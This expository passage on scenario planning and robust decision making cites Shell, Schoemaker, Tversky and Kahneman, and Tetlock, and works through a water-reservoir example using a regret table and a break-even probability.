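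Supporters of scenario planning often cite the oil company Shell, whose planners presented managers with a scenario of sharply higher oil prices shortly before the 1973 oil crisis. One success is weak evidence, because companies seldom publicize scenarios that proved wrong. The management researcher Paul Schoemaker provided some experimental support in 1993, when he reported that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through scenarios. This should help people whose ranges are usually too narrow. But a classroom result doesn't show that scenarios help organizations make better decisions over twenty years, and nobody has run a long trial to test that.

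Scenarios can also distort people's judgment. Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true but often makes it feel more likely. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with professional forecasters. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and typically answered 0.14 percent. Another group judged the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and typically answered 0.47 percent, although the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock found that experts who worked through many scenarios often gave probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent.

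Another problem with scenarios is that people treat them as the full range of possibilities. The solar cost projections all missed the actual fall, and for US energy, past forecast errors gave better ranges than the published scenarios did. Where past errors are available, prediction intervals based on them are therefore a better guide to the range of outcomes, and scenarios are more useful for finding weaknesses in a plan.

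*Robust decision making* uses them in this second way. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organization RAND set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners use a computer model to test a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions that make it fail, change the plan to cope with them, and repeat the test. They aim for a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best plan for any of them.

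Suppose a water company has three plans, with these total costs in millions of dollars:

| Plan | Demand stays flat | Demand grows slowly | Demand grows fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reservoir | 100 | 180 | 400 | 140 |
| Large reservoir | 250 | 250 | 260 | 150 |
| Small reservoir with room to expand | 120 | 200 | 300 | 40 |

Regret is how much more a plan costs than the cheapest plan for the same future. The expandable reservoir is never the cheapest plan, but its regret is never more than $40 million. A company that wants to limit its largest regret should choose it.

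Critics reply that this choice still depends implicitly on probabilities. The expandable reservoir costs $20 million more than the small one if demand stays flat or grows slowly, and $100 million less if demand grows fast. Its expected cost is therefore lower only if the probability of fast growth is more than one in six. If the company has good evidence that the probability is 2 percent, the small reservoir is the better choice unless the company is unusually averse to large losses. The result also depends on which futures the planners include, because including a sufficiently extreme future can make almost any precaution look wise.

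The method still makes the forecasting problem easier. To choose between the two small reservoirs, the company only has to judge whether the chance of fast growth is above or below one in six. It doesn't have to predict demand in 2050 or assign a precise probability to every future.
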